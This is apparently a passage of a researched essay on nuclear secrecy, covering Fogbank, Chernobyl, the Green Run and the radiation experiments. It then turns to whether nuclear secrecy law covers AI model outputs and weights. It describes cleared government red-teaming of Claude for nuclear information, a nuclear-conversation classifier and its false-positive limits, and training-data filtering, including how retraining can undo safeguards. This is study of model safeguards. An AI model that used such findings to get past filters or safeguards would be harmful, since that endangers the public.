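GAO blamed poor management for the delay and did not mention classification as a cause. Secrecy probably made the loss harder to repair. Even Fogbank's composition is classified, according to a former Oak Ridge manager in the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, so no university or company could have studied the material and preserved the knowledge. The secrecy rules allowed the agency to keep a good classified record, but even that might not have helped if the original workers had never realized that the impurity mattered. The NNSA said, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that such difficulties are normal when restarting production of a complex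 material. Companies lose unclassified processes in the same way, so Fogbank is better evidence of the damage done when experts leave than of harm from secrecy.

### What the operators at Chernobyl knew

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 used water as a coolant and graphite as a moderator, and its design was dangerous in two ways. Water absorbs some neutrons, so the chain reaction could speed up when more of the water boiled into steam. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, but each rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the lower part of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore make a surge worse.

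An accident in 1975 at a similar reactor near Leningrad had already revealed major weaknesses, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened near Leningrad or why, because the organizations that ran the plants did not share such information.

After the Leningrad accident, operators did get a new rule requiring them to shut down the reactor if fewer than 15 rods were left in the core. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread. They seem not to have known that with too few rods in place, boiling could make the reaction run away. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators there broke the rule. Feynman had argued at Oak Ridge in the 1940s that people cannot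 safely follow such rules without understanding the physics behind them, and Chernobyl supports his argument.

The flaw in the rods is a less straightforward case. Engineers noticed it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he had recommended. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the plant's own account, adds that tests that December found the same effect at Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The operators on duty in 1986 may not have heard of it, although their organization had been told. Engineers widely believed that the flaw would matter only in conditions that could never arise.

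Soviet officials concealed the flaw in the rods after the accident. In August 1986 their experts told a conference in Vienna that the operators were almost entirely to blame, and did not mention the flaw. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and largely repeated it. Yet a Soviet commission later found that reports to the government had identified some of the design defects by early June 1986. Western analysts independently suggested the rod effect, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. The IAEA's advisers did not publish their revised judgement until 1992.

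They blamed the accident on a weak regulator, poor communication and a lack of "safety culture", and did not name secrecy as a cause. But they were sure that independent reviewers would have found the design defects. Soviet secrecy made such a review less likely because outsiders could not study the design and complain about it. Secrecy does not explain why the designer failed to fix a fault he had reported himself, or why the operators changed the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the intended power.

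The Soviet Union hid an earlier disaster much more completely. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at its plutonium complex near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the authorities had to evacuate thousands of people. They did not publicly acknowledge the explosion until 1989. Although secrecy did not cause the explosion, it kept engineers in other countries from learning that the kind of waste every plutonium producer has to store can explode.

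### The Green Run

In autumn 1949, after the first Soviet bomb test, the US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by detecting the radioactive gases they released. In March 1949, its aircraft had lost track of Hanford's emissions within two miles because the plant's operators had learned to limit them. So on the night of 2 December, the Air Force and the AEC deliberately released far more radioactive gas from Hanford.

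The *ACHRE Report* (1995), by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a panel that President Clinton appointed, describes how Hanford carried out the test that became known as the Green Run. The plant normally let used reactor fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium, which gave the radioactive iodine in the fuel time to decay. For the test, it used "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. Half of the remaining iodine decays every eight days, so the fuel contained about 600 times as much as it would have after 90 days. The plant also turned off the scrubbers that normally caught about 90% of the iodine.

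GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) and the committee give figures for Hanford's iodine releases in curies, a unit of radioactivity.

| Release of radioactive iodine | Curies |
|---|---|
| Green Run, as planners predicted | About 4,000 |
| Green Run, as the plant recorded it | About 7,800 |
| Green Run, as a researcher recalculated it in 1992 | About 11,000 |
| Ordinary production in a typical month of 1945 | Over 45,000 |
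| Ordinary production, 1944–47 | Nearly 685,000 |

The weather was worse than the planners had wanted, and the gas stayed around the site for several days. Iodine levels reached 400 times Hanford's permanent limit in some plants and about 80 times the limit in the thyroid glands of some animals. Nobody had warned the residents, who did not find out about the release for 36 years. The committee judged the likely health effects too small to distinguish from disease with other causes.

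The committee distinguished secrecy about the existence of a risk from secrecy about the technology involved and the purpose of the activity causing the risk. It accepted that the Air Force had good reason to hide the purpose, since the Soviet Union could have taken steps to avoid detection. Hiding the risk is harder to defend. Officials often told the public that a nuclear test was coming without revealing anything about the bomb, and a warning might have let people near Hanford stay indoors or leave. It would not have included the most useful advice, to avoid milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass, because scientists in 1949 didn't yet know that people take in most of the radioactive iodine that way.

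Hanford released most of the iodine during the rush to make plutonium in the war and just after it, when its staff knew less about the danger and how to control it. Openness might not have slowed production, because many Americans would probably have accepted the risk in wartime. But secrecy hindered precautions. When Du Pont, which ran the plant, proposed a practice evacuation, Groves refused because it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project".

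The Green Run seems to have produced little useful intelligence. The committee found no mention of it in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on ways to detect plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine surveys instead.

### Embarrassment and lawsuits

Officials also kept secrets that had little to do with Soviet weapons. During the 1940s, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected people with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of these people and said the existing declassification guide allowed it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials of the new AEC soon reversed his recommendation. In a 1947 memo, the AEC ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments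 that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

The AEC said publicly that only national security justified secrecy, but privately it also kept information secret for reasons of public relations and legal liability. Some of its ethical rules were themselves secret. In 1947 its medical reviewers made "informed consent" a condition for declassifying secret experiments, but few researchers saw the requirement. Records of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments show that people were still citing bad publicity in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

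Research on fallout, the radioactive material that nuclear tests scatter, also involved deception. In the early 1950s researchers collected human tissue to measure how much fallout people had absorbed, and used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn babies. The committee found clear evidence that public relations was a reason for hiding this work, but had trouble finding any security reason. Officials sometimes gave people incomplete information to avoid alarming them. Quist thinks unnecessary secrecy about fallout probably contributed significantly to the public's loss of trust in the AEC.

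AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) reprints the committee's conclusion that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and dishonesty that followed. This is more a moral judgement than a measurement, because no common scale exists for comparing a cancer with a community's loss of trust. It also rests on incomplete records, since officials had often failed to create or keep the documents that would have shown people what they had been exposed to.

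### Decisions without the public

In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, secretly advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead. Ridenour's and Bethe's articles in *Scientific American* came out that spring, so informed public debate largely came after the decision. Americans who voted in the late 1960s also could not know that the nuclear stockpile had reached its peak, because the government kept the totals for those years secret until 2010.

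Members of Congress with clearances could see more than the public, but they still had trouble getting independent advice. Quist quotes a 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article that argued that the only experts on a secret weapon are often people with a stake in it. Congress may then have little choice but to accept the military's assessment.

Secrecy can also distort an election without anyone abusing it. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Intelligence from flights over Soviet territory suggested that this "missile gap" did not exist, but the findings were classified, so his opponent, Vice President Richard Nixon, could not use them. Kennedy won by a very narrow margin. Quist says that classification possibly affected the outcome, and his caution is right because many things could have changed such a close result. The government could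 have announced its conclusion without showing how it knew, but voters would then have had to trust an administration whose vice president stood to benefit.

In 1994 Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, and Representative Larry Combest, a Republican. Its report (1997) concluded that the secrecy system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well" and found that some officials used secrecy to increase their own power or avoid scrutiny. Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) reports that the commission also found leaks had become almost routine. The commission argued that the government could protect secrets better if it had fewer. That is plausible, because people who see trivial documents marked secret may stop taking the label seriously, but the commission had no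 comparison that could prove it.

### The bill

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy estimated that protecting classified information cost more than $5.6 billion in 1995, of which government agencies spent about $2.7 billion and industry $2.9 billion. The total covers all classified information, not only nuclear secrets, and excludes the CIA. The industry figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 23 companies, and a 1989 survey of 14 large firms had led to an estimate of $13.8 billion.

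The government's Information Security Oversight Office estimated the total cost of secrecy at $5.2 billion for fiscal year 2000. Managing classification, which includes deciding what to classify, took $213 million of that, or about 5% of the government's share. Quist suggests that spending more on getting the first decision right might significantly reduce the total. Correcting a decision later can be expensive. Some agencies estimated in 1996 that line-by-line review cost a dollar or more per page, while the National Archives had put bulk review at about seven cents per page in 1992. In 1998 Congress ordered a page-by-page search for nuclear secrets, which was close to the more expensive method.

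None of these figures includes the work that researchers repeated or the mistakes that nobody caught. Quist cites an estimate that security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project, but he notes that nobody has measured such indirect costs well.

### What the delay could justify

Defenders of secrecy can argue that it gained time, and that even the modest delays Union Carbide expected for centrifuges could matter a great deal with nuclear weapons. Some of the harm was unavoidable if secrecy was to cause that delay. Even honest officials could not hide a centrifuge design from Soviet engineers without also hiding it from Americans who might have improved it. This defence does not cover the memo on human experiments, because telling people what doctors had injected into them would not have helped anyone build a bomb.

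Hanford discharged radioactive material into the Columbia River, and in 1954 the plant's manager, Herbert Parker, warned that parts of the river might have to be closed to fishing. Officials worried about the public's reaction and feared that contamination figures would let the Soviet Union work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. Hanford published no figures and no warnings about the fish until many years later. Withholding the figures may have been reasonable, but the AEC could have warned people about the fish without them. In 1949 it had published a pamphlet on radioactive waste that contained no specific numbers.

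### Which safeguards worked?

Critics with clearances have the best record on technical hazards. Segrè discovered the danger at Oak Ridge because the Army eventually let him in. At Hanford, an AEC panel decided after the war that the plant should no longer take wartime risks, and another group began studying its emissions in 1948. By 1949 daily releases of iodine had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak, although the public knew nothing about them. But cleared critics can usually only advise. After the Green Run had already left iodine in the fields, Parker wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat. Truman heard Oppenheimer's objections to the hydrogen bomb and overruled them.

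Outside investigators have uncovered a great deal, usually much too late to prevent harm. In February 1986 activists got the Department of Energy to release 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years, and reporters and residents found the Green Run in them. Senator John Glenn then asked GAO to look for similar secret releases, and it found 12. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, further searches by the Departments of Defense and Energy raised the number to several hundred, including nearly 250 small explosions in one series of weapons experiments near Los Alamos. Reviewers also need their own access to the facts. The IAEA's advisers in 1986 were independent experts, but they relied on information from Soviet officials and reached the wrong conclusion.

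Courts have been a weak check on secrecy. Americans can sue for government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and since 1974 judges have been able to read classified ones in private to decide whether the secrecy is justified. Quist found that by 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a ruling that rejected an agency's classification claim. He knew of one such decision in 1995. Judges are generally even less willing to question secrecy that a statute requires, as the Atomic Energy Act does for Restricted Data.

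Time limits have worked better for ordinary secrets. Clinton's administration classified more documents than it declassified in its first two years, Physics Today noted in 1995. But after his 25-year rule took effect, agencies were declassifying faster than ever before, although many openly defied the rule, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997). Nuclear information benefited less because the rule did not cover Restricted Data.

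Moynihan's commission wanted the law to limit secrecy. According to a summary by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, its proposal would have kept information classified for only ten years unless an agency renewed the decision. After thirty years, the agency would have had to release the information or show that doing so would cause harm. The commission's members in Congress introduced a bipartisan bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but it did not become law. Twenty years later, a witness who had testified to the commission told Congress that most of what it recommended "never happened", according to a transcript on the blog Unredacted.

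## Does nuclear secrecy law reach AI models, and can they be kept from revealing secrets?

Congress never dropped the born-secret rule, and the large language models behind chatbots can now write about atomic weapons for anyone who asks. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue that a model's instructions for building a nuclear weapon could be Restricted Data even if every source was public. They rely on the *Progressive* case, in which the government claimed that a new combination of public facts could be secret.

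Zhang and Henderson also argue that the model itself might be born secret. A trained model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can screen users' questions and the model's answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and loses that control. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if users can extract nuclear secrets from an open model, the whole model, or perhaps just the weights that carry the secrets, could be Restricted Data from the moment of training. With a closed model, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data.

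The Act's wording supports the claim that a model's answers can be Restricted Data, since the definition does not depend on who or what wrote the text. It gives less support to the claim that an open model's weights can be Restricted Data while a closed model's are not. A weapon design in a locked safe is still Restricted Data, so if the definition covers an open model's weights, it should cover a closed model's too. The distinction makes more sense as one about disclosure, because the developer of a closed model can still stop a secret from reaching users, whereas releasing an open model makes the secret available to everyone.

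### Would a developer have broken the law?

To convict a developer of the main disclosure offence, the government would have to prove that the developer intended harm or had reason to expect it. Zhang and Henderson think developers may have supplied that evidence by warning publicly about nuclear and other weapons risks. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that it was substantially closer to such risks than a year earlier. Zhang and Henderson also read Judge Warren's opinion as assuming that the editors had reason to expect harm once the article looked dangerous.

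That reading goes a little too far. Officials had told the editors of *The Progressive* that particular passages were secret, while a company's general warning about future models is much weaker evidence about any one answer. The argument is stronger against an open release, since foreign governments can download the weights. A developer that screens nuclear questions could say it expected to prevent harm, but a prosecutor could reply that the screening shows it knew of the danger.

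The First Amendment is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a model's weights or answers are speech. If they are, a rule against revealing certain information restricts speech based on its content, and the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts have accepted national security as a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But that case concerned people who wanted to work directly with known groups, whereas an AI developer publishes to the general public.

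An order against an open model would also be hard to tailor. Officials could mark passages to cut from Morland's article, but they can't simply cut the nuclear information from a model's weights. A court might have to block the whole model, including its help with medicine and programming, to keep a few answers from the public. But nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, so a judge who reasoned as Warren did about the "disparity of risk" might block the release anyway.

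No court has settled these questions. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the *Progressive* ruling is not binding, so their prediction of a "high chance" of liability looks too confident. When the government acted against released models in 2026, it used export-control law rather than nuclear secrecy law. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, export-control directives led Anthropic to pull two of its models, but such action after release may fail with open models. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that officials have paid too little attention to how export controls apply to what models write, as opposed to chips and weights.

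The Atomic Energy Act could also weaken state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass deaths through nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that the federal Act may already bar states from regulating nuclear information. Even if they are right, the Act would not affect the chemical and biological parts of such a law.

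They want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and guidance on testing for them. Private conversations with officials may be enough for a few large companies, but smaller developers need a clear procedure. The Department of Energy does not appear to have issued such guidance by December 2026. Under its general rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone may write to its Office of Classification with a question about policy. The office aims to answer within 60 days, and nobody is to be penalized for asking. The rule that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide personally applies to information "privately generated by persons". The rules define a person as an individual, a company or another organization, so it is unclear whether that protection covers text from a model. A court would probably treat the model as a tool of the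 person using it.

### How can a developer test for secrets it may not know?

A developer without security clearances can't compile a list of nuclear secrets and check whether its model repeats them. It also can't tell a correct secret from one of the many mistakes that models state confidently. The "no comment" policy in the Code of Federal Regulations stops officials from confirming published secrets. The same reasoning applies if a developer sends the Department of Energy a list of doubtful answers, because a reply would show which ones were right.

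In the earlier illustration with 64 combinations of public answers, an official could reveal the right one by answering six questions, each asking which half of the remaining combinations contains it. A model can list all 64 in seconds, so a developer trying to make its product safe could find the right combination by accident through such questions.

The alternative is for people with clearances to test the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), specialists from the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model, and the findings were kept secret. In October 2024, the White House told the Department of Energy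 to develop the ability to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear risks, using Restricted Data where necessary.

This arrangement avoids giving secrets to the company, but outsiders cannot learn whether Claude ever produced any. If officials announced which models had passed, people might draw conclusions about the others.

### A filter for nuclear conversations

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says in its account of the project that the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to have it. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two kinds. The NNSA gave this list to a single company, whereas wartime censors sent their list of forbidden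 subjects to every editor in the country.

Because Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share its secrets, the company generated artificial test prompts. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to refine the classifier.

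The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. About 73% of the prompts must have been worrying, since missing 5.2% of them produced errors on 3.8% of the whole set. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

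Real conversations are also very different from the test set, because hardly any of them are worrying. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Out of 100,000 nuclear conversations | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |

Only about 9% of the flagged conversations would then be worrying. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running, which is encouraging, although the staff had deliberately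 made those prompts worrying. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be difficult to tell a legitimate researcher from somebody trying to build a bomb.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. But models can do more than repeat what they have read, and the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a credible bomb from public sources. Zhang and Henderson expected the legal risk to grow as models approached the ability of an undergraduate physicist such as Phillips, and the leading models are now well past that level. Khlaaf's doubts about what the project has achieved are better founded, because the evidence that Claude posed a nuclear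 risk in the first place is classified.

### Removing knowledge before training

Only a developer that keeps control of its model can rely on a classifier. Anyone can remove the classifier from an open model or retrain the model, and retraining has quickly undone most attempts to make a finished model forget something. Researchers have therefore tried leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

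O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch with 6.9 billion weights each. They used harmless biology questions related to biological weapons as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on the biology questions and about as well on everything else. Running a more selective version of the filter took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

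The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by retraining them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the removed subject, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. But that is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens used in the original training, so the result is stronger evidence of protection against a hobbyist than against a government.

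The filtered models could still answer a question when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could take advantage of this by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users. This would be a form of compartmentalization, and deciding who needs to know would again be difficult. The researchers also tried mixing false information about biology into the training data, somewhat like the cover story for workers at Oak Ridge, and found no convincing benefit.

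Loosening a filter to keep more useful text also lets more dangerous text through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this problem by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as guessing on medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For filtering whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size.

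Two other studies changed the training itself. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines a subject to a chosen part of the weights, which the developer then erases. If this worked on large models, it would be practical to treat only some of a model's weights as secret. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with repeated steps during training that suppressed medical knowledge. A billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did.

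Together, these results are good evidence that developers can keep a broad subject out of a small model and make it hard to put back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and that cost and errors make it difficult on very large datasets. A government could also use filtering to hide history, and users would see no sign that anything was missing, unlike readers of a blacked-out page. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that simple keyword filters are well suited to removing particular facts or events.

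### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model. Its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had noticed its models getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. It traced the ability to security material in two later training stages. Before releasing the weights, it removed that material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

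Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

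The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model was still very good at hacking. Moonshot said it only wanted to keep an open model from going beyond what the best closed models could already do, and argued that defenders benefit from access too.

One reason for the small effect may be that Moonshot filtered only the later training, so the model probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. The more important reason is probably that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. Medicine is easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge because much of it is particular facts.

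Nuclear weapon design involves both. Developers could plausibly filter out measurements and design details, but a model that is good at physics and mathematics might work some of them out again, as the Livermore physicists did. The filtering studies measured what models had learned about a subject and how fast they could relearn it. They did not test whether a highly capable model could derive what nobody had shown it. American law would do little to stop a company in Beijing from publishing such a model.

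Zhang and Henderson end by doubting that restricting information is the right tool. If ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, they write, governments should perhaps focus on later steps. For a bomb, that would mean guarding plutonium and enriched uranium, much as Phillips wanted.

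## How far does the nuclear record apply to secrecy about AI research?

AI companies also have to decide what to keep secret about their research. They could withhold their training methods, their models' weights, evidence that a model can do something dangerous, or the model itself.

| What a company might withhold | What an outsider could gain from it | Closest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
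| Training methods | A cheaper or faster way to train a similar model | The choice of a route, or a centrifuge design |
| Model weights | The finished model, to run or alter freely | A finished bomb that anyone could copy |
| Evidence of a dangerous capability | Knowledge that something is possible, and perhaps how to do it | The news of Hiroshima, or a test result |
| A whole model, used only inside the company | Use of the model, without a copy of its weights | No close one |

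### What companies withhold now

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had trained and published their own copy.

Companies now withhold much more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, though "everything was published" a couple of years earlier. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its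 overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Companies sometimes publish results while withholding the methods behind them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of how well the company's models had learned to predict text since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's graph in reply. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that laboratories rarely share such data.

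In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies also have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her about the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are, but neither company disputed the report in the replies she quotes.

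On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Under American nuclear law, by contrast, a published secret stays legally secret until officials declassify it. The Chinese rule is more realistic, because no government can recall a file that people around the world have copied.

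### The case for locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner called the training methods that American companies were developing "the nation's most important national defense secrets". He thought the companies protected them about as well as a random start-up would. He cited an indictment that accused a Google employee of stealing AI code by pasting it into a notes app and saving it as PDFs. He wanted companies to vet and monitor staff, give each person only the information they need, and eventually keep their data centres off the internet, with the government's help. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a reckless race.

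He took Szilard as his precedent. In his account, physicists accepted secrecy "just in time", and because Fermi withheld his measurement of graphite, the Germans stayed on "a decisive wrong path" to heavy water. The German records do not support a claim that strong, because the army rejected graphite even though it knew that its own measurement was probably too high.

The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent for Aschenbrenner's other proposals. He thought only dozens of people at each company needed to know the details of a given breakthrough. If spies were as rare as they were on the Manhattan Project, a random group of 50 people would have at most about a 5% chance of including one. But a foreign service would not choose its targets at random, and Fuchs had access because his job required it. Aschenbrenner also argued that America would do better to work at 90% of its current speed and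 keep its lead than to lose the whole lead to theft. The 10% slowdown is only an illustration, and Szilard himself complained that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb.

### The case for open research and open weights

Advocates of open AI care about who controls the technology as well as how fast it improves. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, introduces Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) with a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and with East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava on a phone with no signal. "None of them asked permission, and none of them could have rented this," he writes.

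These examples make a good case for open models in general, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable models, because a farmer checking a leaf does not need a model that can break into computer networks.

A company can also release a model's weights and still keep secret much of how it was trained. *Open Language Models* (Lambert 2026) uses "open-source" for models whose developers release the training data and code along with the weights. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

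Another argument for openness comes from cryptography, where experts trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI used this argument in a joint statement on 5 December, after their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point is a good reason to do the research, but it does not determine how much to publish, and the two companies are withholding their methods.

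### Chips are a weaker barrier than plutonium

The advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models are the nearest equivalent to fissile material. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but he writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated how many it used.

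Chips are also harder to control than plutonium. Few people outside governments and the nuclear industry have any use for plutonium, while ordinary businesses worldwide use AI chips. And running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that controls on materials and on information can depend on each other. After the war, the Western allies tried to hold back the Soviet Union by buying up the world's high-quality uranium ore. But Soviet engineers could make plutonium from poorer ore, and they learned how to use it in a bomb from the stolen American design. Similarly, an AI company with better methods needs fewer chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. By that estimate, stealing a year's progress would be worth about as much as tripling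 the number of chips. He thought American export controls raised Chinese companies' costs by roughly the same factor.

The same essay argues that spies will matter less if companies can reach very powerful AI just by making current models larger, because there would be few decisive ideas to steal. Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress suggests there is a lot worth stealing. He works for a company that profits if people think its methods are special, but he has access to figures that outsiders lack.

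### What a thief would get

Wellerstein doubts that written secrets explain much about which countries got the bomb. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), he said that information people can write down "by itself is rarely sufficient" for technologies like nuclear weapons, because someone still has to turn it into practice. He gave computer viruses as an exception, since a virus's code "is the final technology". He was not discussing AI, but model weights seem similar to virus code in this respect. A thief with suitable chips and ordinary engineering skill can run a stolen model, while the Soviet Union needed four years and a plutonium industry to use what Fuchs gave it.

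Training methods are more like bomb designs. A spy can copy the code, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that he can't easily copy research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would not help China much. It would have a good model but would not know how to make the next one.

That protection weakens as models learn to do research. Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that could automate AI research, because the thief could use it to catch up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have already begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. A stolen bomb could not help anyone design a better one, so the nuclear record is a better guide to the theft of methods than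 to the theft of weights, and it probably understates what stolen weights could do.

### How long a lead lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

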